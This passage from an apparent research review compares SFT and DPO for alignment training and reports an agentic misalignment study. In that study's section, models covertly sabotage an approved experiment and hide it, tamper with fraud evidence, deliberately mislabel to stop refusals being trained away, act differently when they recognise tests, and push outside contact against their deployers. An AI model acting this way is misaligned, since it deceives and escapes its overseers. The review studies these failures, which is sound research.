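Google DeepMind adapted these methods to give Gemini 3 Flash positive traits, and the trial included a direct test of rejected responses. The researchers listed the traits they wanted, generated single-turn advice conversations that showed those traits, and mixed the conversations into the normal SFT data. The resulting models behaved better in situations unlike the training data, including long conversations with users who had delusions and tasks with software tools.

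To compare DPO with SFT, the researchers gave each prompt a second answer that lacked the trait and trained on the pairs. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely, so they switched to the bounded version from Cho and colleagues. They decided the bounded version wasn't worth using because it was only sometimes slightly better than SFT and was harder to keep stable.

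That is good evidence that SFT can teach a production model general traits about as well as preference training can. It doesn't show whether the same is true for rare failures, because the rejected answers were ordinary responses generated without the trait, not dangerous ones that someone had searched for. DPO has its large advantage only when the rejected answer in a pair is a failure the model seldom produces.

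SFT also taught habits that the researchers hadn't intended. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Every example looked reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The data had no examples in which asking was a mistake. Either a rejected response or a few demonstrations that answer "2" could have filled that gap.

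Deleting examples again helped only partly. Many of the synthetic answers opened with a verdict on what the user had said. When the researchers removed all of those answers and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell from 52% to 41%.

### How much the reasons themselves explain

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of stated reasons with a much simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B on math solutions that put the final answer in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. It did so only 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%.

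This agrees with Anthropic's result, but another version of the experiment complicates the explanation. When the researchers replaced the reason with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. With other filler sentences, it boxed between 21.5% and 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this. So stating the rule helped most, but much of the improvement came from something other than the rule's meaning, and the same could be true of the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's data.

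The stated rule is also a minimal reason, since it describes what the model does without explaining why. Once the model has written that it always boxes its answers, it tends to box them, and it did so just as often when the training loss left out the boxed answers themselves.

Behaviour learned through SFT can also fade with further training. de la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models and continued SFT on harmless, unrelated examples that the original Qwen3-32B had answered. At the worst point, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88% of its improvement on the email-agent tests, compared with 39% for the model trained first on the explanatory documents. They ran the experiment only once, but it suggests that developers need to repeat their safety tests after every later round of training, even if the new data looks harmless.

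### Failures in other settings

The original blackmail scenario no longer elicits misbehavior from many production models, but researchers keep finding new scenarios that do. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces and described four kinds of failure.

- **Covert sabotage:** an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 did something covert once, and ten other models never did in a total of 200 runs.
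- **Help with fraud:** a company founder asks an agent to tidy up files that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
- **False labels:** a model has to judge whether another model followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would be used that way, it did so 3.3% of the time.
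- **Coaching a whistleblower:** after its own attempts to contact outsiders had failed, Claude Opus 4.5 supplied a hesitant employee with evidence about a misleading safety claim. It also helped her word a question about the claim for a chat channel shared with researchers at other labs.

These were production models, so the later stages of training had not removed the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the two models in Google DeepMind's comparison. But Lynch and colleagues tested only its production version, so we can't tell whether its tendency to sabotage came from SFT or from a later stage.

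Several Claude models gave false labels to protect refusals they considered right, which raises the question of whether teaching models ethical reasons can lead them to apply their principles too broadly. But Lynch and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without ethical reasons, and they chose cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend.

The rates aren't a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that made particular models fail. A low rate may only mean that they didn't find the right scenario for that model. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail up to 14% of the time in the same scenario.

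Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%. But recognising a test doesn't always prevent misbehaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test, and it still interfered in nearly all of them.
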